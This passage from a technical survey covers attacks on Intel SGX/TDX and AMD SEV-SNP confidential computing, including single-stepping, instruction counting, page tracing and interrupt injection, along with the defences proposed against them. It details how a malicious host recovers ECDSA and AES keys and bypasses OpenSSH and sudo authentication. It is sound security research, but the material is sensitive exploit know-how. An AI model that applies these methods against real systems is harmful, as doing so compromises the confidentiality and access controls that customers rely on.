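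These measurements were noisy even though the host stopped the guest after every instruction. The processor had often started on later instructions by the time the interrupt arrived, and the data they fetched stayed in the cache, so one measurement could contain traces of the next few lookups. In a simpler test with two alternating lookups, the host identified the right cache line 94% of the time with a barrier instruction that kept the processor from running ahead, and 13% without one. For the disk attack, the team trained a neural network to separate each lookup from the later ones. Its accuracy was 86–91% for the tables used in encryption and 25–69% for those used in decryption.

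The host traced 70 block decryptions while the guest opened the disk once. The attacker knew the plaintext for 34 of them because file systems keep predictable data in fixed places. Working out both keys took about 13 hours on a 96-core processor. The disk opened normally, so the customer might never have noticed the attack.

Cryptsetup, the program that manages LUKS2 disks, has since stopped letting headers select a particular version of a cipher. This doesn't help with ciphers such as Blowfish, because every version of them in Linux leaks.

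Wilke and colleagues also timed individual steps, as *Nemesis* had done on SGX. They could distinguish a quick instruction, such as an addition, from a slow one, such as a request for a hardware random number. The times for instructions of similar speed differed only when averaged over many repetitions. The time for a division depended slightly on the numbers involved, though less than it did on SGX.

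### AMD's response

AMD does not treat stepping as a flaw to fix, because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes side channels and, as Asad and colleagues note, timing. Wilke and colleagues knew of no countermeasure for SEV in 2023, and *Obelix* reported in 2025 that nobody had proposed one. AMD would find it hard to copy Intel's approach without a counterpart to the TDX module.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) still describes single-stepping as possible on SEV-SNP. It also notes that AMD's recent processors can virtualize performance counters to prevent side-channel attacks that use them. This should remove SEV-Step's most convenient way to measure steps. It probably doesn't prevent stepping, though, because the accessed bit also reveals zero-steps on AMD's processors, and emptying the TLB eliminated multi-steps in the 2023 tests.

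### Stepping as an aid to tampering

Single-stepping can also help a host change what a guest does, because it lets the host choose the exact instruction at which to interfere. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on AMD processors that changes the guest's stack pointer, which records the program's current position in its store of return addresses and temporary values.

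AMD's processors contain a circuit that speeds up changes to the stack pointer, and an undocumented setting turns it off. The two threads on a core share this setting. If the host changes it from one thread while the guest runs on the other, the processor can wrongly shift the guest's stack pointer by an amount the host chose in advance. The guest may then return to the wrong part of a program or read the wrong value.

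StackWarp can also work without single-stepping. The host can find roughly the right moment by making a nearby page unavailable, which is precise enough for some targets. To recover an RSA key, for example, the host only has to cause an error somewhere in one half of a calculation.

Stepping gives the best precision, and 92 of 100 test injections succeeded at a single step. Zhang and colleagues used it to attack two programs that control access to a Linux system. They got past the password check of OpenSSH, which handles remote logins, in 7 of 10 attempts, and gained administrator rights through sudo in 16 of 20. The sudo attack shifted the stack pointer just before one instruction and restored it at the next, which would be very difficult without single-stepping. Constant-time code offers no protection, because the host alters the computation instead of observing it.

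AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the problem to inadequate access controls on the setting and says that AMD has released mitigations. These address the setting but leave the host able to single-step the guest. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar search on an Intel processor with TDX and found no comparable flaw.

### Intel's countermeasure

Intel designed TDX with stepping attacks in mind. A simple stepping attack succeeded against an early version during Intel's own security review, and Intel says the TDX module has prevented that attack since version 1.0. The countermeasure consists of a detection heuristic and a prevention mode.

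When an interrupt stops the guest, the heuristic checks how far the guest has moved through its code and how long it has been running. If its position has advanced by more than twice the length of the longest possible instruction, the module treats the guest as having executed at least two instructions. In version 1.5, the time threshold is 4,096 ticks of the processor's timestamp counter, or about 1.5 microseconds if the counter runs at 2.8 GHz. If either check shows enough progress, the module returns control to the hypervisor as usual. Otherwise it switches to prevention mode.

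In prevention mode, the module chooses a random number from 1 to 32 and lets the guest execute that many more instructions before the hypervisor regains control. During this time, the module blocks all interrupts and single-steps the guest itself, using a processor feature that forces an exit after each instruction. The hypervisor is supposed to detect only that the guest has stopped, not how many instructions it executed. The module also limits how many page faults a guest may have without making progress, so the hypervisor can't zero-step it indefinitely by withholding a page.

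### Slowing the guest down

*TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) defeated the heuristic's time check by slowing the core. On modern Intel processors, the host controls the core's speed, but the timestamp counter ticks at a constant rate regardless of that speed. The host slowed the core until entering the guest, executing one instruction and leaving again took more than 4,096 ticks. The module therefore classified the interruption as normal and did not activate prevention mode.

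The host still had to recognize zero-steps. According to the *TDXdown* website, neither the accessed bit nor the performance counters work for this on TDX, so the team used the cache. After each interrupt, they timed reads of the guest's code page with the wrong encryption key, a method related to the one TDXRay later used. A slow read showed that the guest had executed an instruction. On a fifth-generation Xeon processor, they stepped through 1.26 million instructions with no multi-steps and only 0.8% zero-steps.

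To prevent this attack, they suggested removing the time check and relying only on the guest's progress. If the module required the guest to execute at least two instructions, the host could no longer advance it by a fixed amount. Only the first instruction after an interruption is artificially slow, so the host can't reliably stop the guest after exactly two.

### Counting instructions through the countermeasure

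The team's other attack, StumbleStepping, works even if the heuristic detects every stepping attempt. The host triggers prevention mode on purpose and counts the instructions that the module lets the guest execute.

Each time the module re-enters the guest, it accesses a record of the guest's virtual processor. The host can't read the encrypted record but can locate it, because the hypervisor supplied the memory for it. A program on another core watches one cache line of the record and counts the accesses. On the team's machine, the module accessed a suitable line twice per entry. Each entry executes one instruction, so 100 accesses meant 50 instructions, and the host could recover the count that the random number was meant to hide.

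The host can't choose where each burst of instructions ends, but a page fault stops prevention mode immediately. The host can therefore start and end its count at known points by withholding pages that the guest uses just before and after the code of interest.

The counts contain some noise, which grows with the length of the code. In tests on loops of just over 200 instructions, runs that differed by two instructions had clearly different averages, but the host could mistake one for the other from a single measurement. StumbleStepping also reveals less than true single-stepping because the host can't examine memory accesses after every instruction. The host therefore can't distinguish two branches with the same number of instructions that differ only in the order of their memory accesses.

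Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth proposed that the processor execute the whole random number of instructions in one entry, so that the host would have no separate entries to count. Intel would have to extend the processor feature that the module uses.

### How a division reveals a nonce

To show that an instruction count could expose a real key, the team attacked wolfSSL, the main target of *CopyCat* on SGX. As in that attack, they could calculate the private key once they had the first few bits of enough ECDSA nonces, but this time the flaw was in how wolfSSL generated the nonces.

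A nonce must be a random number below a public limit n. Some libraries, including Mbed TLS and Botan, draw random numbers until one is small enough. WolfSSL and OpenSSL drew a larger number, divided it by n and kept the remainder. This gives a suitable nonce, but how long the division takes depends on the numbers involved.

The division works much like long division on paper. The program estimates a digit of the answer from the leading digits, multiplies to check it, and reduces it if the product is too large. Suppose n is 1,003, and the program rounds it to 1,000 for its estimates. If the random number is 7,500, the estimate is 7. The product 7 × 1,003 is 7,021, which is less than 7,500, so the estimate is correct and the remainder is 479. If the random number is 7,010, the estimate is again 7, but 7,021 is too large, so the program reduces the estimate to 6 and gets a remainder of 992.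 A correction like this happens only when the random number is just short of a multiple of n, so it reveals that the remainder is close to n.

The effect is strong for secp160r1, an elliptic curve whose n is slightly larger than 2¹⁶⁰. If the program makes a correction, the nonce's first bit is almost always zero and the next 15 are ones. In wolfSSL, the code executed 178 instructions without a correction and 230 or 239 with one. The difference was large enough for StumbleStepping to detect without errors in a single run.

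Corrections are rare, at about 15 per million signatures. The host therefore had to watch 700,000 signatures to find the 12 it needed. At 15 bits each, they provided 180 bits of information, more than the length of the key, and a lattice calculation then found the key in under two seconds. The team used true single-stepping to recover a key from OpenSSL in a similar way:

| | wolfSSL | OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|
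| Method | StumbleStepping | Single-stepping |
| Elliptic curve | secp160r1 | brainpoolP224r1 |
| Leading bits revealed by a useful signature | 15 | 7 |
| Signatures observed | 700,000 | 170,000 |
| Signatures used | 12 | 33 |
| Time to collect them | 56 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Normal time per signature | 0.01 ms | 0.33 ms |
| Time per signature under attack | 4.77 ms | 32.98 ms |

An earlier study had reported the flaw but dismissed it as negligible. That may be true for many curves, since the leak is small when n begins with a long run of ones. Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth failed to recover keys for two larger Brainpool curves, where only three or four bits leaked at a time. They also simplified the test by having their own program request the signatures and give the host the library's location in memory. Earlier page-tracing attacks suggest that a real host could find the location without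 this help.

WolfSSL corrected the flaw in version 5.6.6. OpenSSL's developers acknowledged it and were working on a fix when the study appeared.

### Stepping past the improved countermeasure

The *TDXDown* (2024) team reported both attacks to Intel in October 2023. A year later, Intel announced that version 1.5.06 of the TDX module had an updated countermeasure against single-stepping. Intel rated the problem 2.5 on a ten-point severity scale and said that it posed "very little risk in real world environments". It added that the cryptographic libraries had flaws that needed fixing whether or not they ran in TDX. Intel did not consider StumbleStepping a flaw in TDX, because the countermeasure was never meant to hide how many instructions a guest had executed.

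The announcement does not describe how the new countermeasure works. According to the abstract of the Black Hat Europe talk *Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX* (2024), external and internal researchers had separately found two ways around the old countermeasure, and the new version prevents both.

Researchers published a way around the improvement in less than a year. In August 2025, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues acknowledged in *TDXploit* that version 1.5.06 had stopped all known single-stepping attacks, but they presented a new one. The weakness was in the countermeasure's random numbers. A computer usually calculates such numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and anyone who learns the generator's internal state can predict the numbers that follow.

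Rauscher and colleagues recovered this state by running a confidential VM on the same machine. Presumably they could observe from inside it what the module hides from the hypervisor. They could then predict how the countermeasure would treat the victim and control whether the victim executed one instruction or several. Their steps were correct more than 99.99% of the time, which they say is better than without any countermeasure.

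Each step took 3.7 milliseconds, however. At that speed, the 22,000 or so steps of the *CopyCat* attack on DSA would take 81 seconds instead of 75 milliseconds.

The team demonstrated the attack on ECDSA in OpenSSL. They also tested six other side-channel techniques on TDX and found that the host can apply the processor's cache-flushing instruction to a guest's private memory. The flush time depends on whether the data is cached, so the host can watch any memory location in the guest. They used this method to recover a complete AES key from 8,986 encryption traces of an AES implementation that uses lookup tables. In their summary, they attribute that result to the cache method, not to stepping.

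Another attack combined the two to recover the secrets behind time-based one-time passwords from a single trace. Authenticator apps calculate these short login codes from the current time and a secret shared with the server, so anyone who obtains the secret can generate all future codes.

### Whether the newest module is safe

Intel (2025) released a fix for TDXploit the same month. In its advisory, Intel describes the flaw as a predictable seed in a random number generator, credits the five researchers, and rates the severity at 3.3. The flaw affects module versions before 1.5.16 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and before 2.0.8 on Xeon 6. Later versions should prevent the attack as published.

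That is weaker evidence than a test showing that the corrected countermeasure withstands stepping, and the advisory includes no such test. The advisory also does not cover the cache-flushing method, and Intel had already declined to address StumbleStepping in the module.

A joint review by Google and Intel did not settle the question either. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues examined version 1.5 of the module during 2025 and reported their findings in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). They mention TDXdown and TDXploit but excluded attacks that reveal a guest's memory access patterns. They focused on the 34,862 lines of code that Intel had added since version 1.0, much of it for moving a running guest to another machine.

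The reviewers found one flaw that let the hypervisor fully compromise a guest and four that leaked the module's own confidential memory. The countermeasure is part of the module, so a host that could exploit the first flaw would not need to single-step the guest.

They also used Google's Gemini models to look for code in which a wrong prediction might make the processor speculatively read memory that it should not. The models produced about 200 reports for 97 of the module's functions. The reviewers spent three days removing duplicates and false alarms, which left 16 candidates. Intel had already fixed nine, and five of the others were new flaws that affected security.

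The reviewers considered an attack that combined page tracing with migration. By blocking a page, the host can stop a guest before and after it writes a value. If the host could export the encrypted page both times and get identical ciphertexts, it would know that the value had not changed. The module prevents this by encrypting every export with a new counter value. The reviewers estimated that forcing the counter to repeat would take about 2,285 years.

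Intel fixed all five flaws in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. In August 2026, Intel (2026) published another set of module flaws with an overall severity rating of high.

A customer benefits from these fixes only if the host installs them. The attestation report includes the module's security version number, so a customer can refuse to use a machine with an old version. According to Swidowski and colleagues, Intel can also make attestation mark older versions as less secure, but whether it does depends partly on how serious the flaw is. Intel rated both stepping flaws low, so a customer worried about stepping should set a minimum version instead of relying on Intel to flag older ones.

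## Hiding progress from the attacker: AEX-Notify and its limits

SGX has no counterpart to the TDX module, so the host's operating system takes control directly whenever it interrupts an enclave. Intel designed AEX-Notify to let the enclave protect itself when it resumes. When AEX-Notify is enabled, the instruction that normally continues the interrupted program instead starts the enclave at a fixed entry point, where a handler runs before the program continues.

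Constable and colleagues, from Intel and three universities, designed AEX-Notify and wrote a handler that uses it against single-stepping. The handler is part of the enclave, so the host can't alter it. A new processor instruction returns from the handler to the interrupted program without leaving the enclave. Leaving would empty the TLB and undo the handler's preparations. The host can still interrupt the enclave any number of times.

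### What the handler should prevent

The design has two security aims. The first is to prevent the host from reliably advancing the program by exactly one instruction, or from holding it at one instruction with repeated faults. The second, called obfuscated forward progress, is to prevent the host from detecting, after resuming the enclave, whether the program has moved forward within a page or by how many instructions.

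To prevent exact single-stepping, a defense must hide the enclave's progress from the host. If Intel had only added a random delay to each resumption, the host could have set its timer for the shortest delay. Most interrupts would have arrived too early, but the host could have used the accessed bit to identify and discard them. Stepping would have been slower but just as exact. If the host can't tell an early interrupt from a successful one, every mistake makes its instruction count wrong.

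Constable and colleagues did not try to stop page tracing. They expected the handler to reduce the precision of cache attacks that rely on frequent interrupts, but did not claim any particular improvement.

### From the interrupt back to the program

SGX-Step relies on a slow page-table lookup. The handler does this lookup in advance, so the program's next instruction finishes too quickly for the timer to hit it.

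The handler first decodes the next instruction to find out what memory that instruction will use. AEX-Notify is off at this stage, so the host can single-step the handler itself. An ordinary decoder looks instructions up in a table, and the host could see which entries it read. The handler therefore uses a constant-time decoder, which takes 369 to 729 processor cycles. The decoder never reads past the end of the current page, because a fault on the next page would reveal that the program had stopped within the last 15 bytes of the current one.

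The handler then turns AEX-Notify back on and repeatedly reads from the program's current code page, its stack pages and any data page the next instruction needs. This loads the address translations into the TLB and the contents into the cache. If the instruction will write to memory, the handler also reads one byte at that address and writes it back. Otherwise, the program's first write to the page would cause another slow lookup, in which the processor sets the bit that marks the page as changed. The handler also calls a return instruction on the code page to check that the host hasn't made that page non-executable.

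Finally, the handler waits another 20 cycles with 50% probability, then jumps to the program. The team considered this random delay an extra precaution that the defense didn't depend on.

If an interrupt arrives during the preloading or the delay, the handler starts again when the enclave resumes. Constant-time code restores the saved values, so the host sees the same behavior whether it interrupted the handler or the program.

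The decoder handles 98% of the instructions in 106 programs and libraries from three common SGX toolkits. For the other 2%, the handler still preloads the code and stack pages, but the host may be able to slow down accesses to other data.

### Hit rates and cost

Constable and colleagues tested the handler with a more precise timer than SGX-Step's. They tried to slow the next instruction in several ways and counted how often an interrupt hit it:

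| What the host did | Successful single-steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 4.2% |
| Cleared the accessed bit | 10.7% |
| Competed for the first-level cache | 11.2–11.8% |
| Competed for the second-level cache | 11.4–22.3% |
| Competed for the third-level cache | 3.0–14.1% |

They also turned off the processor's caches, which made each memory access take more than 2,000 cycles. This slowed the enclave but made its timing so erratic that only 0.08% of 10,000 attempts succeeded.

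Even at the highest success rate, about 22%, the chance of ten steps in a row succeeding is 0.22¹⁰, or roughly one in 3.8 million. The host also wouldn't know which attempt had succeeded. The team concluded that the host couldn't simply average its observations over many runs, as attackers do with noisy side channels.

The protection lengthens each resumption from 6,500 to 10,300 cycles and adds no overhead while the program runs uninterrupted. If the operating system interrupts the enclave once every million cycles, the total slowdown is less than 0.4%.

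*TLBlur* (Vanoverloop, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel now includes the handler by default in its software kit for SGX, and that AEX-Notify is available on Xeon processors from the Sapphire Rapids generation onward and through updates on earlier Xeons with SGX. A remote party can use attestation to check that the platform supports the feature and that the enclave has turned it on.

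### Telling the handler from the program

Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) found a way to detect the enclave's progress despite the handler. In *AEX-NStep*, they used Hyper-Threading to run a spying program on the same processor core as the enclave. The 2023 threat model had explicitly allowed the attacker to do this.

The spy and the enclave compete for the core's resources, so the spy can observe the enclave's activity indirectly. It repeatedly reads a performance counter that records the cycles in which the core did no work. SGX stops the enclave from affecting the counters for its own thread, but this counter covers the whole core. The handler's preloading loop produces a recognizable pattern in the readings.

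The team trained a classifier to tell from 120 readings whether an interrupt had landed in the handler, before the program completed an instruction, or after it had made progress. In a test on a series of additions, the classifier was right about 94% of the interrupts it labeled as progress, and it found 89% of the interrupts that landed after progress. The host could therefore discard most early interrupts again, though without the certainty that the accessed bit provided.

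The host also needed its interrupts to arrive close to the program's first instruction. Dutly's team turned off the caches on the enclave's core, which made the preloading ineffective. Turning off the caches had made the timing too erratic in the 2023 tests, where the host set its timer before resuming the enclave. In the new attack, the spy sends the interrupt after the enclave has resumed, when much of the unpredictable delay has already passed.

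The random delay gave little protection. If an interrupt lands during the delay, the handler keeps the same random choice when it restarts. If several interrupts in a row fail to get past the handler, the host can infer that the delay is on and wait slightly longer. Dutly and colleagues point out that making a new random choice at each restart wouldn't help much either, because the host could assume there was no delay and discard the attempts in which it was wrong.

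When the enclave ran additions that took five cycles each, about 45% of the correctly identified interrupts after the handler were single-steps. When it ran instructions that do nothing and take a quarter of a cycle, none were single-steps, though about 25% advanced the program by two instructions. The 45% isn't directly comparable with the 2023 rates, which included every attempt, because in the new attack most interrupts land in the handler and the host discards them.

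### Counting without exact steps

Dutly and colleagues used these techniques for two kinds of attack. In one, probabilistic single-stepping, the host runs the same code many times and averages the number of interrupts that get past the handler. A longer branch gives the host more opportunities to interrupt the program, which raises the average. With 40 runs for each guess, the host guessed a secret bit correctly about 70% of the time when the branches differed by one instruction, 85% when they differed by three and 95% when they differed by six.

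The team used this method to recover a six-letter secret from SGX-Step's string-comparison example. Averaging over 250 runs per guess, the attack needed 3,493,950 interrupts and took eight hours. Without AEX-Notify, the same attack needs 73 interrupts and takes less than a second. AEX-Notify therefore increased the number of interrupts needed almost 48,000 times, but did not prevent the attack. An attacker without interrupts would do worse still, since SGX-Step's developers found no significant timing difference even after averaging 100,000 measurements of the whole call.

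Averaging works only if the secret stays the same from run to run. For secrets that change each time, such as the nonce in a signature, the team developed lower-bounded multi-stepping. The host times one interrupt to arrive only after the shorter of two branches would have finished, and uses a page fault to detect the end of the branch. If the interrupt arrives before the page fault, the program must have taken the longer branch. The host doesn't need the classifier, because it avoids interrupting the handler.

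This method can miss the longer branch, especially when the difference is small:

| Extra instructions in the longer branch | Times detected in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 63 |
| 4 | 155 |
| 8 | 431 |
| 16 | 483 |
| 32 | 995 |
| 64 | 1,000 |

Missed cases matter little if the host can wait for more signatures. False alarms do more harm to the key calculation.

The team recovered a signing key from wolfSSL through the nonce-truncation flaw that the TDXdown attack had exploited. A useful nonce makes the program execute about 52 more instructions, so the host timed its interrupts to produce two for a useful nonce and at most one for an ordinary nonce. It observed 922,933 signatures in 5 hours and 42 minutes and flagged 16 as useful. The expected number was about 14, so a few of the 16 were probably false alarms. Calculating the key requires 12 useful signatures, so the team tried random selections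 of 12 until one gave the key, which took 2,726 attempts and two minutes.

A smaller difference was much harder to exploit. In an older version of wolfSSL, the number of leading zeros in the nonce changed the path by only two instructions. Typically, 50% to 60% of the flagged signatures were correct, and the team did not recover a key. The team estimated that, with its available computing power, the calculation would take about 30 years at 50% accuracy and 15 days at 60%.

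### What a ban on core sharing would leave

Both attacks depend on unusual conditions. The spy has to share the enclave's core, and turning off the caches makes the enclave 275 to 500 times slower while the host is watching the code of interest. The host must also use page faults to find that code. In the wolfSSL experiment, the team inserted markers into the program to simulate this step.

The slowdown wouldn't necessarily alert a customer. The signing attack averaged about 22 milliseconds per signature, which a remote user could easily mistake for network delay. The slowdown would be much more noticeable in an enclave that did long calculations.

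Turning off Hyper-Threading would remove the shared core. Intel already recommends this because of other flaws, and SGX attestation reports whether Hyper-Threading is on. According to Vanoverloop and colleagues, the host can't turn it back on without restarting the machine. A customer can therefore refuse any platform that has it enabled, although turning it off reduces performance for everything else on that machine.

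Without a shared core, the spy could no longer use the core's counter to watch the handler, and would find it harder to time interrupts precisely. This should stop probabilistic single-stepping in its published form. Lower-bounded multi-stepping might still work because it doesn't need to observe the handler, but it would need another way to send well-timed interrupts, perhaps from a different core. Dutly and colleagues did not test this.

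The host could still turn off the caches, trace pages and interrupt the enclave. The team suggests that Intel also hide all of a core's performance counters and stop the host from changing the cache settings while an enclave is running. But they expect attackers to find other ways to slow instructions and observe the handler. Making enclaves uninterruptible would be more thorough, but it would require major changes to SGX and could let an enclave monopolize the processor.

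As far as Dutly's team knows, AEX-Notify has so far prevented exact single-stepping, as it was designed to do. However, a host that shares the enclave's core can still track the enclave's progress. AEX-Notify remains a useful defense for a program that handles each secret only once, but it is much less reliable for a service that signs millions of messages with the same key.

### Blurring the page trace

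AEX-Notify's standard handler preloads only the pages that the next instruction needs, so the host can still trace later page accesses. Vanoverloop and colleagues repeated the 2015 attack on libjpeg and could still reconstruct recognizable pictures. Their defense, TLBlur, uses AEX-Notify to hide accesses to many more pages.

A compiler adds code that records when the program last used each page. After an interruption, a handler looks up the most recently used pages and loads their translations into the TLB, so the host can't see the program use those pages again.

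Suppose a program's main loop is on page A. For each bit of a key, the loop calls a squaring function on page B, and if the bit is 1, it then calls a multiplication function on page C. The host normally sees the page sequence A, B, A, C, A for a 1 and A, B, A for a 0. If the handler preloads the last three pages used, the host sees only the program's first visit to each page, however long the key is.

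For libjpeg, preloading 30 pages hid everything about the picture except its number of eight-by-eight-pixel blocks. The picture's shape remained uncertain, since a picture with 25,000 blocks could have any of 24 combinations of width and height. These results came from a tool that recorded the enclave's page accesses and simulated the TLB, so they depend on how closely the simulation matches a real processor.

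Keeping the record made programs 2.24 times slower on average. The handler also took about 250,000 cycles per interruption for a program the size of libjpeg, compared with 13,000 for the standard handler on the same machine. With one interruption every million cycles, the total slowdown would be about 2.8 times. Shinde's compiler made programs about 700 times slower on average without manual help.

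TLBlur still reveals the first use of each page, and a program that needs more pages than the handler preloads will leak more. The prototype supports only single-threaded programs and does not address cache attacks. It also assumes the customer has verified that Hyper-Threading is off, because a spy on the same core could push translations out of the TLB.

TLBlur should also make the AEX-NStep attacks harder. Those attacks use page accesses to decide when to start and stop counting, and Dutly and colleagues acknowledge that hiding these accesses makes those moments harder to find.

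### Making every step look the same

Another defence allows the host to count a program's instructions but makes the count useless. *Obelix* describes a compiler that divides a program into blocks that each have the same number of instructions, with reads, writes and slow instructions in the same positions. A host that single-steps the program therefore sees the same pattern in every block.

The program keeps its code blocks in oblivious RAM and copies each one to a separate area before running it, so page and cache traces don't reveal which block it chose. It handles its data similarly. Where the host can read encrypted memory, the program also keeps changing the stored values or their locations so repeated data doesn't produce recognizable ciphertext.

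Unlike AEX-Notify, this method needs no special hardware and also works in AMD's confidential VMs. It can hide secret code as well as secret data. The developers tested pairs of instructions with a million measurements each and could not distinguish a multiplication from a simple copy. They could distinguish a division, so divisions get their own positions in the blocks. They concede that a better-equipped attacker might find differences they missed.

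Hiding this much is extremely slow. The table gives the times for several small tasks on an AMD processor, with all the protections turned on:

| Task | Unprotected | Protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small modular exponentiation | 0.217 microseconds | 37 microseconds | 171 times |
| AES encryption | 0.134 microseconds | 217 microseconds | 1,607 times |
| RSA | 1.06 milliseconds | 83 seconds | 78,750 times |
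| Elliptic-curve key exchange | 0.89 milliseconds | 78 seconds | 88,852 times |

The method is practical only for small pieces of code that run occasionally, such as a license check. A developer can mark just the sensitive functions for protection, but those functions must not call outside libraries, because the calls would reveal to the host where the program is in its execution.

### Looking for too many interrupts

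Several older defenses try to detect an attack by the unusually high number of interruptions it causes. They often slow programs only slightly. Vanoverloop and colleagues list a slowdown of 1–4% for Déjà Vu and 5–40% for Varys, a 2018 system that watches the area where SGX saves an interrupted enclave's registers. However, busy servers also produce bursts of harmless interruptions, so a limit high enough to avoid false alarms leaves room for an attack.

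AEX-Notify's handler avoids this problem because it protects the program after every interruption, suspicious or not. It also imposes no penalty when the host tries again, which matters for the AEX-NStep attacks. The millions of interrupts in the attack on the six-letter secret could trigger an alarm, but lower-bounded multi-stepping can take as few as one interrupt per run, which would be very hard to distinguish from normal operation.

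An enclave could use both approaches. An AEX-Notify handler runs at every resumption, so it can count interruptions accurately, whereas Varys checks the saved registers at intervals and can miss some. The handler could continue to preload pages after ordinary interruptions and shut the program down if interruptions became too frequent. *QuanShield* (2023) proposes a harsher response, in which an enclave destroys itself when attacked through interrupts. This limits how much the host can learn from one run, but any false alarm would stop the service.

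AMD's confidential VMs have no counterpart to AEX-Notify, but they can use a clock that the hypervisor can't manipulate. *TrEEStealer* notes that a guest could use this clock to detect unusually frequent interrupts, but not to prevent them.

### An equivalent for confidential VMs

The Flashbots post *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* proposes TDExit-Notify, which would let software in a TDX guest respond to an interruption by preloading or clearing sensitive memory. The software could also stop the VM after more page faults than expected in normal use. The post argues that this would be more flexible than restricting the call that blocks pages, because attackers can also use other kinds of interruption.

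Running an SGX enclave inside an ordinary VM would not provide the same protection. According to the post, AEX-Notify can't detect faults in the second stage of address translation, which the hypervisor controls.

TDX already has a limited form of notification. It counts certain exceptions that the hypervisor causes in a guest and can send the guest a special exception when there are too many. Shutemov (2023), in *x86/tdx*, turned this off in Linux because the special exception could arrive at any point, including in parts of the kernel that could not handle it safely. An enclave is easier to interrupt safely because its handler always starts at a fixed entry point with the program's registers already saved. A useful TDExit-Notify would need a similarly safe way to interrupt an entire operating system.

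The constant-time handler would probably need changes too. Vanoverloop and colleagues think TLBlur could work on TDX with such a notification, and on AMD's processors after a firmware update, but developers would have to recompile the programs they wanted to protect. On AMD systems that let the hypervisor read encrypted memory, the program's record of its page use could leak through changes in the ciphertext.

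Only Intel can add the feature to TDX, and in August 2026 Jo and colleagues could still trace a guest's pages. AMD's added protections let a guest control which interrupts it receives, but Asad and colleagues note that even the newest, Secure AVIC, does not restrict when interrupts arrive.

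## Interrupt injection: making the protected program harm itself

Interrupt injection means delivering an interrupt or exception that no real event caused. The host does this to make a confidential VM or enclave run one of its own handlers at the wrong moment, so that the handler changes data the host can't access. Page tracing and single-stepping leave a program's results correct, because the processor restores every register before the program continues, but injection can corrupt them by turning a failed login into a successful one or putting a false number into a calculation. As with StackWarp, constant-time code offers no protection.

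*HECKLER* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes physical timer interrupts from virtual interrupts by where they go. The hypervisor handles a physical timer interrupt, usually without the guest detecting it, while a virtual interrupt goes to the guest, whose kernel runs the handler.

### Why a guest accepts a false interrupt

Guests need virtual interrupts because the hypervisor controls the physical timer, disks and network cards and has to notify the guest when one of them needs attention. On x86 processors, each interrupt has a number from 0 to 255, called its vector. Vectors 0 to 31 are for exceptions, which the processor raises when an instruction needs special treatment. Vector 0, for example, means a program tried to divide by zero.

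On a computer without a hypervisor, a division error comes from the processor, so kernel programmers had little reason to check that a division had really taken place. A hypervisor could forge the error, but it had nothing to gain because it could already read and change the guest's memory. Confidential VMs block that access but run much the same kernels, whose handlers still treat every interrupt as genuine.

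On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor writes a vector into the VM's control block, and the processor raises that interrupt before the guest's next instruction. The hypervisor doesn't need a precise timer, because it can take as long as it needs to prepare the interrupt once the guest has stopped at the right place. On TDX, the hypervisor puts an interrupt request in a buffer, and the hardware delivers the interrupt through the guest's virtual interrupt controller.

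Schlüter's team tried all 256 vectors on both systems. On SEV-SNP, 12 of them affected a running application. On TDX, only vector 128 did.

### A system call that no program made

Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel. A 32-bit Linux program traditionally makes one by putting the service's number in the eax register and executing an instruction that raises interrupt 128. The kernel performs the service and writes the result into eax. Many 64-bit kernels still support this method so that old programs keep working.

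If the hypervisor injects vector 128, the kernel treats it as a system call from whichever program is running. It reads the system call number from eax, tries to perform that call, and overwrites eax with the result. Programs also use eax for the return values of functions, so the hypervisor can change a return value by injecting the interrupt just after the function returns.

The Heckler attack used this against the remote-login program OpenSSH. Its password-checking function returns 0 in eax if the password is wrong. If the host injects the interrupt as the function returns, the kernel treats the 0 as a request for service number 0, an internal operation that programs aren't supposed to request. The kernel rejects the request and writes the error code −4 into eax. OpenSSH checks only whether the value is zero, so it accepts the wrong password.

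In principle, the host could trigger any system call this way, including one that copies a secret into memory the host can read. But the other registers would have to hold suitable arguments at that moment, and such moments are hard to find. Of the 328 system calls that Schlüter and colleagues examined, only 40 needed no register besides eax. The team relied only on changing a zero to a nonzero value, which was enough to defeat a login check.

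The second target was sudo, which lets authorized users run commands as the administrator. Before sudo asks for a password, it checks whether the user's password is blank. Changing the result from zero to a nonzero value makes sudo skip the password prompt. Where OpenSSH doesn't allow the administrator to log in directly, the host can use two false interrupts to log in as an ordinary user with sudo rights and then attack sudo.

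### Finding the right moment

The host uses page tracing to decide when to inject. In the team's build of OpenSSH, the password-checking function and its caller were on different pages. The host made both pages non-executable and waited for the guest to fault on the caller's page, then the password function's page, then the caller's page again. At the last fault, the password function had just returned, so the host injected the interrupt before letting the guest continue. If both functions had been on one page, the host would have needed single-stepping.

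Finding these two pages was harder because their guest-physical addresses change each time the VM starts. The team first recorded about 82,000 pages that the guest executed while booting, and excluded them as belonging to the kernel. It then made repeated login attempts with a wrong password and kept only the pages that every attempt used, about 236 on average. The team knew from 392 earlier boots of its own copies of the VM that a login attempt used one of the two pages 9 to 11 times and the other 5 to 7 times.

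These counts, together with the expected order of the faults, left an average of 2.24 candidate pairs. A single injection into OpenSSH succeeded 44.7% of the time. An injection at the wrong page either had no visible effect or crashed OpenSSH, which then restarted automatically, so a host could probably try again. Tracing lengthened one login attempt from 14 to 774 milliseconds. The team points out that the host could do all this after attestation, while the VM is still starting up and the customer cannot yet access it.

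The sudo attack was more reliable because the attacker already had an ordinary account on the guest and used it to run a small program that repeatedly jumped between the two relevant pages of a shared library. This made the pages easy to recognize in the trace. Every attempt on SEV-SNP then succeeded with one interrupt.

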